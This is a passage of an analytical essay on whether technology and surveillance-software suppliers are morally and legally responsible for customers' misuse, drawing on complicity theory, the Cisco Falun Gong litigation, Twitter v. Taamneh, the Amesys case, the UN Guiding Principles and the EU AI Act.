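Companies that call their products neutral usually want to establish something further: that they don't have to answer for what customers do. Even if a product really is neutral, that conclusion needs a second premise, which people seldom state:

1. The tool is neutral.
2. If a tool is neutral, only the people who use it are answerable for what happens with it.
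3. So the maker is not answerable.

If a man tells a shopkeeper that he is going to kill his brother that evening, buys a sharp kitchen knife and commits the murder with it, almost everyone would blame the shopkeeper for selling it. Yet a kitchen knife embodies no moral value on any of the accounts of embodied value compared earlier, so the second premise is false. Counting the sale as a use of the knife would avoid this counterexample, but suppliers would then be users too, and the premise would not exempt any of them from responsibility.

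Pitt can accept all of this, because the neutrality thesis assigns praise and blame to what people do, and selling is something people do. A supplier who relies on the thesis can therefore still be blamed for selling the knife, even though the knife is not to blame.

Conversely, if a product is value-laden, it does not follow that its maker is guilty or that its user is less guilty. Someone who tortures a prisoner with thumbscrews is no less guilty than someone who does it with pliers. The maker of a value-laden product is also not responsible for everything that results from its use. The imaginary company that copied billions of photographs for its face-search engine wronged the people in them. But if an officer uses the engine to correctly identify a suspect and then beats him, the company is not responsible for the beating unless it had some reason to expect it.

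Pitt's worry that critics excuse users by blaming machines depends on this reverse inference. It also depends on the assumption that any blame given to the maker reduces the user's share, but a getaway driver's guilt doesn't reduce the gunman's. Miller adds that technology sometimes leaves people no choice, as when a wall around a luxury housing complex forces neighbours to walk around it. But this excuses people only for what the technology forces them to do, and no plate-search system forces an officer to look up a former partner.

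The cases fit into a grid:

| | The maker has no reason to suspect anything | The maker knows what the buyer intends |
|---|---|---|
| **General tool** | A shop sells a knife to a stranger, who kills with it: no blame | The shop sells a knife to the man who announced a murder: serious blame |
| **Purpose-built tool** | A workshop makes a furnace part from a drawing, believing it is for a bakery, and the part goes to a death camp: no blame, unless it should have asked | Engineers design furnaces for a death camp: very serious blame |

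The bottom right-hand case has occurred. According to a 2012 article in The New Atlantis, somebody calculated how many corpses the Nazi crematoria could burn efficiently, and somebody sketched the fake shower taps that deceived the prisoners. The person who sketched the taps must have known their purpose.

The verdict changes from left to right in both rows, but much less from top to bottom. Design still matters, because the bottom-left case is rare. People who build something for a single purpose normally know what that purpose is. The more plainly a system's design serves a wrong, the harder it is for the developer to claim ignorance, and this is the main way embodied values affect responsibility.

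### What a developer can foresee

A company that makes millions of knives can be certain that someone will use one to stab somebody, and we don't blame it for that. It can't tell which buyer will do it, and refusing to sell to anyone would deprive many cooks of knives while barely hindering the few killers, who would find another knife. The shopkeeper could prevent a particular crime, or at least make it harder, by giving up one sale.

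Suppliers of police software are often somewhere in between. They can't tell which officer will misuse the system, but they know that some will, and they can take precautions short of refusing to sell. Suppose that one plate search in 10,000 is improper, so that 12 million searches include 1,200 improper ones. If a supervisor spent two minutes approving each search, the checks would take 400,000 hours. If they stopped half of the improper searches, that would be about 670 hours of checking for each one stopped. Now suppose the software flagged the most unusual 1% of searches, and these included 40% of the improper ones. Checking only those would take 4,000 hours and, if the checks still stopped half of the improper searches they covered, would stop 240, at about 17 hours each. A developer could reasonably reject the first precaution as too time-consuming, but would need a good reason to reject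 the second.

Ignorance does not always excuse developers. Heyndels argues that designers of new technologies that many people will use have a great responsibility to assess the harm those technologies might do. Because of function creep, assessing a system once, when it is sold, is not enough.

### The customer's free choice

A supplier might accept that it foresaw misuse and still object that the customer made the decision. The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré set out the classic version of this objection. Oxford Royale's *Causation and Responsibility in Criminal Law* explains their view with the example of a fire, which needs a dropped match, oxygen and something to burn. We call only the match the cause because the rest is normal background. Hart and Honoré hold that another person's later act breaks the chain of causation only if it is "free, voluntary and informed".

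The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, applied this idea in *R v Kennedy* in 2007. Kennedy had prepared a syringe of heroin for a man who injected himself and died. According to PastPaperHero's *Novus actus interveniens*, the judges overturned Kennedy's manslaughter conviction because the man had made a voluntary and informed choice. They left in place Kennedy's conviction for supplying the drug.

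That case is of limited use to software suppliers. The man who chose to inject was also the man who died, whereas the person who chooses to run a search is rarely the person it harms, and the people being watched have not agreed to anything.

The second is that he knew what was in the syringe. The officers who arrested Kevin Spruill on a warrant that, by his account, they had already served lacked that kind of knowledge, because eWarrants listed the warrant as outstanding. Their act was voluntary but misinformed, so on Hart and Honoré's test it doesn't break the causal chain. The test therefore protects a supplier less when its product misleads an honest user than when the product works perfectly for a dishonest one.

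Even in the second situation, it shows less than suppliers need. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the law* points out that causing a harm is neither necessary nor sufficient for legal responsibility. People also answer for helping or encouraging others to do harm, or for giving them the opportunity. The shopkeeper could therefore be responsible for helping, even though he did not kill the brother. In civil courts, a later act does not break the chain of causation if it was reasonably foreseeable, according to Mills & Reeve's *Novus actus* (2023). A deputy who uses plate cameras to stalk someone acts freely, but the stalking is foreseeable.

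### Helping and sharing the purpose

Complicity is responsibility for contributing to a wrong that someone else commits. In *On complicity and compromise*, Lepora and Goodin (2017) distinguish it from co-operating in a wrong. Co-operators are all principals who bear full responsibility, while an accomplice makes a secondary contribution that causes, or might cause, part of what the principal does. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a summary of their book, applies the distinction to surveillance. A researcher who improves a face recognition algorithm contributes to the harm that others do with it, but may not be to blame. Consultants who customise and install a biometric database so that an oppressive government can track innocent people are principals. Falun Gong practitioners accused Cisco of roughly this in their lawsuit over its work for the Chinese police.

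Lepora and Goodin break an accomplice's blame into four factors:

- *R*, responsibility, depends on whether the accomplice acted voluntarily, knew of the contribution and knew that the act was wrong.
- *B* is the badness of what the principal did.
- *C*, contribution, depends on how essential the help was, how close it came to the wrong, whether the accomplice could reverse it and what part the accomplice played in the planning.
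- *S* is the extent to which the accomplice shared the principal's purpose.

They combine these as

blame = (*R* × *B* × *C*) + (*R* × *S*)

Suppose a software supplier's customer persecutes a religious minority. Let *B* be 0.8 and *C* 0.4, and let *S* be 0 because the supplier does not share the customer's aims. At first the supplier has only vague grounds for suspicion, so *R* is 0.1 and its blame is 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.4, or about 0.03. When a refugee group sends it proof of the persecution, *R* rises to 0.9 and its blame to about 0.29, although the software has not changed. If the supplier then comes to share half of the customer's purpose, the second part of the formula adds 0.45.

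Nobody can measure these quantities, so the formula is useful mainly for its structure. Because *R* multiplies everything, someone forced at gunpoint to open a vault is complicit but not to blame. An accomplice who doesn't want the wrong to happen can still deserve blame. The second part seems mistaken because it ignores how bad the wrong is, so sharing the purpose of a petty fraud would add as much blame as sharing the purpose of a massacre. No factor measures whether the tool embodies a value, so design can affect the result only through what it adds to the contribution or reveals about knowledge and purpose.

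The *Ethics & International Affairs* review of *On Complicity and Compromise* explains that Lepora and Goodin deliberately set a low threshold for complicity so that people recognise early that they have "a case to answer". Sometimes they have a good answer, as Oskar Schindler did when he contributed to the German war effort and saved more than 1,700 Jews by doing so.

The philosopher Christopher Kutz holds that I am accountable for what others do when I intentionally take part in their wrong, whatever difference I actually make. Pauer-Studer (2018) quotes this Complicity Principle in *Complicity and Conditions of Agency*. One of Kutz's examples is an engineer who designs control modules and has reason to believe that the company also puts them into land mines. Another is Miriam, a pacifist whose laboratory does research that the US Defense Department funds and will probably use in weapons.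 Miriam says, "I only work in the lab", but Kutz replies that her work there makes sense only as part of the larger project.

Pauer-Studer objects that Kutz relies too much on psychology, because some people deceive themselves so well that they feel no tension between their job and the purpose it serves. On this view, a better test is whether someone's harmless description of their job is coherent given the practices that define it. An engineer who says "I only draw maps" while adjusting a map to show where deportation targets live fails this test, even if the remark is sincere.

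Kutz's principle fits employees and long-term partners best. If a student publishes free matching software and a police force later downloads it, the student has not joined the police's project in any ordinary sense.

### "Someone else would have sold it"

Accomplices often say that the wrong would have happened anyway. A company that sold the police a search engine could argue that a rival would have sold them one otherwise, so its sale made no difference and it isn't responsible.

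The claim that a rival would supply the system anyway is often doubtful. Suppose that a system would produce 1,000 wrongful searches a year, and that if its developer refuses to sell it, there is an 80% chance that a rival supplies an equally harmful one six months later. Refusing would prevent an expected 600 wrongful searches in the first year (all 1,000 if no rival appears and 500 if one does) and 200 in each later year. It can also alert the public or encourage rivals to refuse.

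Suppose, though, that a rival would certainly build the system at once if the developer refused. The philosopher Jonathan Glover's 1975 paper *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* examines this excuse. In its best-known example, 100 armed bandits raid a village and each steals a different villager's meal, a bowl of 100 beans. The next week, each bandit takes one bean from every bowl. The villagers go just as hungry, but now no bandit has made a noticeable difference to anyone. If differences that small didn't matter, no bandit in the second raid would have done anything wrong.

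Glover's bandits each make a tiny difference, whereas a replaceable supplier may make none. But someone can contribute to a harm without making a difference to whether it happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two hunters who independently shoot the same person at the same moment. Either shot would have killed, so each hunter can truthfully say that the victim would have died anyway, but nobody concludes that neither is responsible. One explanation is that each shot belonged to a set of conditions sufficient for the death. On that account, the company contributed to the police search because the police used its software, even if they would otherwise have bought another product.

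Gardner (2007) holds in *Complicity and Causality* that accomplices must contribute causally, and that they do so by affecting what the principal does. Kutz drops this requirement, arguing that individuals rarely make a difference to the worst harms of modern life, so a rule that counts only individual effects would leave nobody accountable. *Christopher Kutz on Complicity* discusses the airmen who bombed Dresden in 1945. Any one of them might have had no effect on the number of deaths, but we would think badly of an airman who did not care for that reason. Kutz and Gardner disagree about why replaceable contributors are responsible, but on both views a supplier is responsible if the police actually used its software, even if another supplier could have replaced it.

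A better version of the excuse is "if we don't sell it, a less careful company will". This could be true, and it resembles Schindler's justification. But a company that makes this argument concedes that it has something to justify, and it must show what its care achieved. The claim is weak if the company leaves its audit tool optional, as Flock did until 2026.

### Many hands

Responsibility for harm caused by modern software is hard to assign. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum called this the problem of "many hands". When many people contribute to a harm, each may have done or known too little to seem responsible. One of Nissenbaum's cases was the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave massive overdoses to six patients between 1985 and 1987. Its programming errors might have done no harm if the manufacturer had kept the hardware safety locks of earlier models and taken the first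 complaints seriously.

A person's responsibility for a harm does not shrink just because many others contributed to it. Lepora and Goodin's formula gives each accomplice a separate score, and the scores need not add up to one. Similarly, in most legal contexts, someone who is only one cause of a harm can still be held responsible for all of it.

Having many hands involved does divide knowledge. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) lists three reasons why an organisation may not know about risks in the AI it uses. Suppliers may keep what they know confidential, they may not realise that they created a risk, or the risk may arise only when parts from different suppliers interact. Something like the third happened when eWarrants and Odyssey, two products from the same company, interacted.

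For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 people who build AI in companies, universities and open-source projects on four continents. The participants readily acknowledged that AI could do harm, but nearly always thought someone else in the supply chain should deal with it. They also believed that developers have more control over the consequences as a product gets closer to a specific use.

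The developers furthest from the final use were the most likely to call technology neutral. One compared his work to making pipe-making equipment for a buyer who then turned the pipes into gun barrels, and said, "I don't know how I stop [harm], because I didn't make the gun." An engineer who built machine-translation demonstrations expected the next engineer to deal with bias, and held the client who deployed the service ultimately responsible. But being closer to the customer didn't reliably change this attitude. The technical lead of a company making virtual reality for defence clients was glad that programme managers kept him away from users.

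Widder and Nafus connect this to modularity, the practice of building software from self-contained parts so that nobody has to understand the whole. Modularity is excellent engineering, but it also leads people to treat whatever lies outside their part as not their responsibility. One participant who did research for the military worried more about statistical bias in weapons than about whom his customers would use them against.

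Some developers, however, found that they had partial control over how their work was used. One company cancelled a contract after the press reported what the customer was doing. A team removed tools that made it easy to turn software for *finding* faces into software for *recognising* them, knowing that a determined user could still do it. Another team, asked to track the movements of garment workers, saw from the training videos that the workers were there from 6 a.m. to 9 p.m., and let the project slide until the client gave up.

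Widder and Nafus found participants through contacts, public emails and paid recruitment, so the study can't show how common these attitudes are, but its findings fit earlier and later work. *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019) reported that developers assigned the main responsibility to users even when they themselves felt committed to preventing harm. Ruster's literature review, *Responsible AI Practices*, lists perceived neutrality and modularity among four common barriers to responsible practice. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes a "nobody's fault" environment in which each company can plausibly redirect blame. *No One to Blame* (2026) sorts the conditions that defeat accountability for AI into 20 themes, including diffusion across organisations.

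### Speer's defence

Albert Speer was Hitler's architect and, from 1942, his armaments minister. Katz (2005), in *On the neutrality of technology*, reads Speer's defence at the Nuremberg trials as an appeal to neutrality, the claim that a mere architect need not concern himself with the political and moral meaning of what he builds for his master.

The defence also depended on ignorance. At Nuremberg, Speer accepted overall responsibility but denied that he had known of the extermination of the Jews. The judges convicted him for his part in forced labour, finding that he knew the workers he asked for would be brought by force. They did not need to decide whether an arms factory embodies a value. In a 1971 letter, made public in 2007, Speer admitted that he had been present when Heinrich Himmler announced that the Jews would be killed.

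Speer's memoirs are more useful on how the excuse affects other people. He wrote that he had exploited "the technician's often blind devotion to his task", and that these people worked without scruples because technology seemed morally neutral. Speer had an interest in sharing the blame, so this is imperfect evidence, but it describes the same habit that Widder and Nafus found in far more ordinary circumstances. His account does not refute the neutrality thesis, because a dangerous belief can still be true. Pitt could say that the technicians reasoned badly from a true belief, since designing a furnace for the SS would not have been neutral even if the furnace itself was.

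### Suppliers who stay

A hammer's maker makes one decision, to sell it, and then loses touch with it. Software suppliers often stay involved for years, as Tyler did under its ten-year eCourts contract. A supplier may host the system, update it, train the customer's staff and be able to switch the service off. Gilbert + Tobin's *AI in your supply chain* summarises research on this difference. Programs used to pass from company to company, but now the customer's data does, and each company keeps control of the service it provides.

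A supplier's continuing involvement affects nearly every factor in the account of complicity. Its trainers and support staff learn how customers really use the system, so a claim of ignorance becomes less believable. Hosting and updating the system are new contributions, made much closer in time to any given search than the original sale. A supplier that can switch a service off can also reverse its contribution, unlike the maker of a hammer.

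A supplier's continuing involvement also affects its responsibility for failing to prevent harm. Gardner thinks that everybody has reason to prevent wrongs, whoever commits them, but that failing to stop someone else often doesn't make a person an accomplice. People are usually better placed to control their own conduct than to supervise others, but a supplier that hosts every search is unusually well placed to supervise. Miller makes the related point that new abilities can change our duties. Judges at the early Olympic Games decided races by eye, but relying on eyesight alone became irresponsible once photo-finish cameras existed. Likewise, once a supplier can easily require a case number for each search, it needs a reason for not doing so.

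The difference in responsibility between a software developer and a toolmaker depends on their relationship with the customer, not on software as such. A shop that keeps renting a crowbar to the same man, and reads about a burglary after each rental, also has more responsibility than a one-time seller. But a company that installs a program on a police force's own isolated computers and has no further contact with the force is much closer to a hammer maker. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (2023) argues that how developers release a system can affect who should carry which responsibilities.

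Asking more of suppliers that stay involved creates two difficulties. The first is that a supplier could limit its responsibility by arranging not to know, for instance by never looking at the logs. Holding it responsible for what it could easily have learned removes most of that advantage. The second is harder to solve, because a supplier that inspects every search to catch misuse becomes another organisation watching the same people. A police force may also have good reasons to keep an investigation secret from a private company. It may be better for the supplier to build in checks that the customer, a court or an independent auditor operates, and to look at individual searches only when those checks raise an alarm.

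### A graded test

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* proposes sharing out responsibility by each party's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm, while the organisation that uses the system remains primarily responsible. Adding shared purpose from Lepora and Goodin gives four questions to ask about a developer whenever a customer does something wrong with its product:

| Question | Low | Middle | High |
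|---|---|---|---|
| What did the developer know, or could it easily have learned? | People misuse everything | Similar customers have misused the product, or it has a dangerous fault | This customer is doing it |
| How much did the product add? | Little, compared with ordinary means | It made the wrong much easier | The developer adapted it for the wrong, or its error did the harm |
| What can the developer still do? | Nothing after the sale | Change the terms or settings at the next renewal | Stop it now |
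| Does the developer share the purpose? | No | It advertises the harmful use or earns extra from it | Yes |

A developer's responsibility depends first on how much it knows about a customer's harmful use of its product. A developer that knows little, and didn't avoid finding out, is not to blame, though it may still owe help repairing the harm. A developer with some knowledge owes precautions, which should be stronger the more the product contributes, the more control the developer keeps and the worse the harm is. A developer that knows a lot needs a positive justification for continuing to supply the product. One that shares the customer's purpose and helps carry it out is a principal. None of this reduces the customer's own blame.

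Here is how five cases come out:

| Case | Knowledge | Addition | Control | Purpose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knife sold to a stranger | Low | Low | Low | Low | Nothing to answer for |
| Knife sold to the man who announced a murder | High | Middle | Low | Low | To blame for selling it |
| eCourts, as the plaintiffs describe it | Middle | High | High | Low | Owed repairs and warnings before going live |
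| Flock and the protest searches | Middle | Middle | High | Low | Owed mandatory checks earlier |
| ELITE and the Oregon raids | At least middle since the testimony | Middle or high | Not public | Palantir denies it | Has a case to answer |

The test gives eCourts a worse result than the knife sold to a stranger, and applying it doesn't require deciding whether court software embodies a value. The developer of a general product still has an advantage, because such a product usually scores lower on the first two questions. But the developer loses that advantage as soon as it adapts the product for one customer or learns what that customer is doing.

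ELITE is the hardest case to grade because the public doesn't know who chose the "immigration nexus" category or who wrote the instruction to turn off the filters. If ICE alone did both, Palantir's addition is in the middle, and its main duty is to respond to what the officers' testimony revealed. If Palantir's engineers did either one knowing how ICE would use the map, they adapted the product for the sweeps, and the company can no longer defend itself by saying it merely integrates data.

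## Where law draws the line for suppliers

To decide whether a supplier is responsible for a customer's acts, courts and lawmakers look at what the designers built the product to do, what the supplier wanted or knew, and whether the supplier kept helping after the sale. They rarely ask whether the product is neutral. Philosophers of complicity weigh all of these together, but most legal rules focus on one or two, so a sale can comply with one rule and break another. A lawsuit against the Californian networking company Cisco involved all of these factors.

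### What Cisco allegedly built

In 1999 the Chinese Communist Party began a campaign against Falun Gong, a religious movement with tens of millions of followers. Party officials called it a *douzheng*, or violent struggle, and it involved torture, detention and forced conversion. To find believers, the authorities planned the Golden Shield, a national system for monitoring internet use. The plaintiffs say that China lacked the technology to build it and that Cisco won several of the contracts after 2001.

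Thirteen Chinese nationals and one US citizen sued Cisco and two of its executives in 2011. They say that the police found them or their relatives through the Golden Shield and then detained and abused them. The Ninth Circuit's *Doe I v. Cisco Systems, Inc* (2023) summarises their complaint, which describes much more than the sale of routers:

- Cisco's engineers compiled a library of "signatures", patterns of online activity typical of Falun Gong believers, and added new ones through regular software updates.
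- Cisco marketed an email tool as able to spot the pictures that believers forwarded to each other.
- The system joined records of believers' families, contacts and interrogations into "lifetime" profiles that officers could open anywhere in China.
- Cisco trained security officers to use the system, including agents of Office 610, which the party had created to suppress Falun Gong.

The complaint also cites evidence of what Cisco knew, including a company presentation that listed *douzheng* among the project's purposes. Shareholders proposed resolutions about human rights abuses in seven different years between 2002 and 2010, and the US State Department had reported on the persecution annually since 1999.

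No court ever tested these allegations at trial. Judges assume that a complaint is true when they decide whether a suit may proceed. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which filed a brief supporting Cisco, describes the same events as lawful sales of networking equipment that US export rules permitted.

### The Ninth Circuit's test for complicity

The plaintiffs relied mainly on the Alien Tort Statute, a law of 1789 that lets US federal courts hear foreigners' claims about wrongs that violate international law. A district judge dismissed the case. In 2023 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, revived the claims against the company. Drawing on decisions of war crimes tribunals, it held that a supplier aids and abets a violation if:

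1. its help has a substantial effect on the violation; and
2. it knows that its help will assist a crime, or is aware of a substantial likelihood that it will.

Neither condition concerns the nature of the product. Cisco argued that its tools could have been used lawfully, which is a legal version of the argument from opposite uses. The judges responded by citing the Zyklon B case of 1946, in which a British military court convicted two men of supplying the SS with a chemical for killing lice, knowing that the SS would use it on people. In another post-war case, judges acquitted industrialists over sales of poison gas because the evidence did not show that they knew what it was for. The guilt of people who supplied a gas with a legitimate use therefore depended on what they knew. A defender of neutrality could accept this, but a product's neutrality does not protect suppliers who know how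 it will be used.

Cisco also argued that a supplier must have "specifically directed" its help toward the crime. That requirement came from a 2013 judgment of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal, which rejected it the next year. The Ninth Circuit noted that judges had convicted Charles Taylor, the former president of Liberia, partly for supplying rebels in Sierra Leone with radio operators and satellite phones, which also have innocent uses.

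Design still mattered as evidence of what Cisco knew, since a signature that recognises Falun Gong activity has no other obvious use. Tailoring the system also made Cisco's help more effective. The judges gave that help more weight because China could not have built an equivalent system at the time, which makes it hard to argue here that someone else would have sold it.

The most contested part of the test is knowledge. Two other federal appeals courts require a supplier to act with the *purpose* of helping the crime, a standard they took from the treaty that created the International Criminal Court. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Ninth Circuit Allows Human Rights Claims Against Cisco to Proceed* noted that the ruling deepened this split. A company that sells to torturers only for the money, and doesn't care whether anyone is tortured, meets the knowledge standard but perhaps not the purpose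 standard. The Ninth Circuit thought Cisco would probably have met both, since the plaintiffs say it won the contracts by tailoring its work to the persecution.

Cisco's last defence was that the export rules required licences for police batons, whips and shields but not for networking software, which it took as permission to sell. The judges replied that rules which do not regulate a sale cannot protect it from other laws. This seems right, since a shop that needs no licence to sell knives can still be guilty of helping a murderer.

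### What the Supreme Court decided

On 23 June 2026, the US Supreme Court reversed the Ninth Circuit by six votes to three in *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe*. Justice Amy Coney Barrett's majority opinion is mostly about who may create a cause of action, the legal right to sue over a particular wrong, and contains little about surveillance.

The Alien Tort Statute lets courts hear certain cases but does not itself create a right to sue. In *Sosa v. Alvarez-Machain* (2004), the Court said that judges could, with great caution, recognise new rights to sue over violations of international law. The majority now held that they never can, for three main reasons. Such suits usually require a court to judge the acts of foreign states, which risks harming foreign relations. Creating rights to sue is a job for Congress, and the Court had become much stricter about this since 2004. Congress had also already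 addressed part of the subject in the Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991. The majority did not change the rule for three eighteenth-century offences (piracy, violations of safe conduct and offences against ambassadors), but Falun Gong's claims involved none of these. Because judges could not create a right to sue over the abuses themselves, they also could not create one over helping to commit them.

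The US plaintiff had also sued the two executives under the 1991 Act, under which anyone who "subjects" a person to torture is liable. The majority held that "subjects" means causing the torture, and that the Act covers helpers only if Congress says so. Justices Jackson and Kagan agreed with the result on this point, and only Justice Sotomayor dissented.

On the Alien Tort Statute, Sotomayor wrote for all three dissenters. She argued that the Court was overruling *Sosa* without admitting it, and that the Congress of 1789 had expected the statute to have practical effect at once. If judges may hear suits over piracy without an express right to sue, she saw no reason to exclude suits over torture. She also doubted that this case endangered foreign policy, because Congress and the executive had repeatedly condemned the persecution, and China was not a party and had filed no objection. Such suits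 had also not overwhelmed the courts, which had received about 300 of them by 2022.

The dissent has the better argument about this case, since a suit against an American company over work in California seems unlikely to damage foreign relations if the government's own condemnations had not. But the majority's argument doesn't depend on that, because if only Congress can create a right to sue, courts can't create one even when doing so would be wise.

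The Supreme Court did not decide whether designing a system to find members of a persecuted religion is complicity in their torture. Its reasoning about the Alien Tort Statute would have applied equally if Cisco's own staff had carried out the torture. Cisco did not dispute before the Court that international law recognises aiding and abetting for all the abuses alleged. The Washington Legal Foundation can fairly call the ruling a victory for Cisco, but the Court did not find that Cisco did nothing wrong. The reversal does mean that the Ninth Circuit's test is no longer binding.

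The ruling matters most to people harmed abroad. People harmed inside the United States can bring ordinary claims such as negligence, so the eCourts plaintiffs in North Carolina did not need the Alien Tort Statute.

### Services open to everyone

In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court did address complicity, because Congress had expressly made people liable for aiding terrorism by "knowingly providing substantial assistance". The family of a man killed in the Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub in 2017 sued Twitter, Facebook and Google. The family alleged that the companies knew the group used their sites to recruit and raise money, and that the companies' algorithms recommended the group's videos to interested users.

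The Court rejected the claim unanimously. It reasoned that a weaker connection between the help and the attack requires stronger proof of deliberate participation. The companies had treated the Islamic State like their billions of other users, a relationship the Court called "arm's length, passive, and largely indifferent". Their algorithms matched content to users whatever the content was. If knowing that bad people use a service were enough for liability, phone companies would be liable for drug deals arranged by phone.

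The Court did leave room for other cases, such as a supplier that provides a routine service in an unusual way or sells especially dangerous goods. It cited a 1943 decision about a drug company that mailed a doctor far more morphine than any ordinary practice would need. Morphine is a legitimate medicine, but the quantity showed that the doctor was distributing it illegally.

*Taamneh* supports part of the argument from generality. Offering everyone the same service is evidence that a supplier has not joined any one customer's project. But this defence weakens as the supplier works more closely with its customers, as surveillance companies usually do. Flock has contracts with a few thousand agencies rather than an open website with billions of users. The plaintiffs suing Cisco say it wrote software for one customer's campaign and trained the people running it, which would put it at the opposite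 extreme from Twitter.

### Criminal charges in France

Under the French penal code, by contrast, a person who knowingly helps someone prepare or commit a crime is an accomplice, so a prosecution does not depend on judges creating a right to sue. French judges can investigate a French supplier for complicity in torture committed abroad, even if the customer's own state is unwilling to act.

Amesys, a French company, sold surveillance technology to Muammar Gaddafi's government in Libya. TRIAL International's *Amesys and two of its executives* records that Paris prosecutors saw too little evidence to investigate in March 2012. An investigating judge opened a case anyway that May, and an appeal court let it continue. Six Libyan victims later joined it. Dozens of documents from Gaddafi's security services, which came to light in 2016, reportedly showed officers using the Amesys technology to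 track, arrest and torture opponents.

In June 2021 investigating judges charged Philippe Vannier, the former head of Amesys, with complicity in torture over the Libyan sale. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *French executives of Amesys and Nexa Technologies face torture charges* reports that the judges also charged three current and former executives of a related company, Nexa Technologies, with complicity in torture and forced disappearances over a sale to Egypt. The centre's *Surveillance & torture in Egypt & Libya* adds that they extended the investigation to sales to Saudi Arabia.

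In November 2022 the Paris Court of Appeal confirmed the charges against Amesys and its executives, cancelled those against two employees and ordered the investigation to continue, according to FIDH's *France* (2022). In France, such charges mean only that investigating judges have found serious or consistent evidence. FIDH, the human rights federation whose complaint helped to start the case, was therefore premature in saying that surveillance companies could no longer hide behind alleged ignorance. No verdict has been reported in either the Libyan or the Egyptian case, more than 14 years after the first investigation opened.

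### One sale under the UN Guiding Principles

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, are not binding law, but governments and companies often use them to decide what a supplier is responsible for. They distinguish between companies that cause a harm, companies that contribute to it, and companies whose products are directly linked to it through a business relationship.

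As an invented example, suppose a company sells a national police force a face recognition system for finding missing children. The police later detain people who attended a peaceful vigil. How the company is involved depends on further facts:

| What the company did | Involvement | What it owes |
|---|---|---|
| Its own staff secretly collected passers-by's faces to test the system | It caused a harm to privacy | Stop, and repair the harm |
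| At the police's request, it added a feature that names everyone in a crowd, although it knew that officers were arresting peaceful protesters | It contributed to the detentions | Remove the feature, press the police to stop, and help repair the harm |
| It supplied only the original system, and officers broke the contract by searching for mourners one at a time | The detentions are directly linked to its product | Press the police to stop, with no duty to compensate |

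In the last row, the company must use whatever leverage it has, such as withholding updates or refusing to renew. If that fails, it should consider leaving, but it must weigh the harm leaving would do, for example to the search for missing children.

A company can move between these categories. John Ruggie, who drafted the principles, described a continuum between contributing to a harm and being linked to it. A company's place on it depends on factors including whether it enabled or encouraged the harm, whether it should have known of it and how it responded. If the company in the last row reads about the detentions and renews the contract unchanged, it may become a contributor even if its software stays the same. These categories suit suppliers who stay involved after the sale better than rules based only on conduct at the time of sale.

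### Purpose and misuse in the EU's AI Act

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) regulates products before anyone is harmed. It calls the developer a "provider" and the customer a "deployer". Most of a provider's duties depend on the system's *intended purpose*, which is the use the provider states in its instructions, technical documents, advertising and sales statements. If that purpose is on a list of high-risk uses, the provider must assess risks, keep technical records and make human oversight possible. The list includes many systems that identify people by physical features, and some for policing, border control and the courts. Ordinary number-plate reading is probably not on the list.

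If providers decide the intended purpose, they could be tempted to describe it narrowly. But the Act considers advertising when determining that purpose, so a company that promotes its product for watching protests can't rely on a manual that mentions only missing children. Providers of high-risk systems must also plan for *reasonably foreseeable misuse*, meaning use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. An obvious example is an officer using a face search to find out whom a former partner is seeing.

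The Act also bans some practices outright. The bans that matter most for surveillance cover:

- AI that builds face recognition databases by untargeted scraping of images from the internet or CCTV;
- predicting that a person will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits;
- sorting people by their biometric data to deduce such things as their race, religion or political opinions;
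- inferring people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons;
- police use of real-time remote biometric identification, such as live face recognition, in public places, except for a few purposes such as finding kidnap victims or preventing an imminent terrorist attack.

Some of these bans are narrower than they look. Because of the word "solely", one ban does not cover risk scores that support an officer's assessment of facts linked to a crime. It also does not cover software that predicts where burglaries will happen, because that software assesses places rather than people. Police can still run face recognition on recorded footage, though this counts as high-risk.

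### Who carries the duties

A customer can take over the provider's duties. If a police force buys a general search platform and changes its purpose so that it becomes a high-risk system for assessing suspects, the force counts as the provider of the new system. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation that amended the Act in July, then requires the original supplier to share technical documents, disclose known limitations and failures, and give access for testing.

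The original supplier escapes these duties if it has clearly specified that customers are not to turn its product into a high-risk system. The restriction can therefore have legal effects even on a customer that ignores it. Oddly, the police force that ignored it gets less help in making its system safe. The exemption protects suppliers of ordinary software from customers they cannot control, but it also benefits a supplier that puts the restriction in its terms of service and never enforces it.

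The Act does not apply to systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever uses them. If a company sells the same face recognition software to an intelligence service and a police force, the Act can cover only the police force's copy. If the intelligence service also uses its copy for ordinary policing, the exclusion does not cover that use. The exclusion reflects the limits of the EU's powers over its members and does not imply that intelligence software is less dangerous.

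A separate 2021 EU export regulation covers most sales to customers outside the EU, like those of Amesys. Its rule on surveillance items depends on both what the item was designed for and what the exporter knows about its intended use. The exporter needs a licence for certain items "specially designed" for covert surveillance if the authorities tell it that the buyer may use them for internal repression or serious human rights violations. An exporter that learns of such a plan on its own must report it.

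### What applies in December 2026

The amending regulation postponed most of the rules that would affect police software. SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms* gives the new dates, and PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act* reports that lawmakers proposed delaying the rules for uses including biometrics, law enforcement and border management.

| Rules | Date they apply |
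|---|---|
| The surveillance bans listed above | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties on makers of general-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 |
| New ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | December 2026 |
| High-risk duties for stand-alone systems, including those for police and borders | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for AI built into regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

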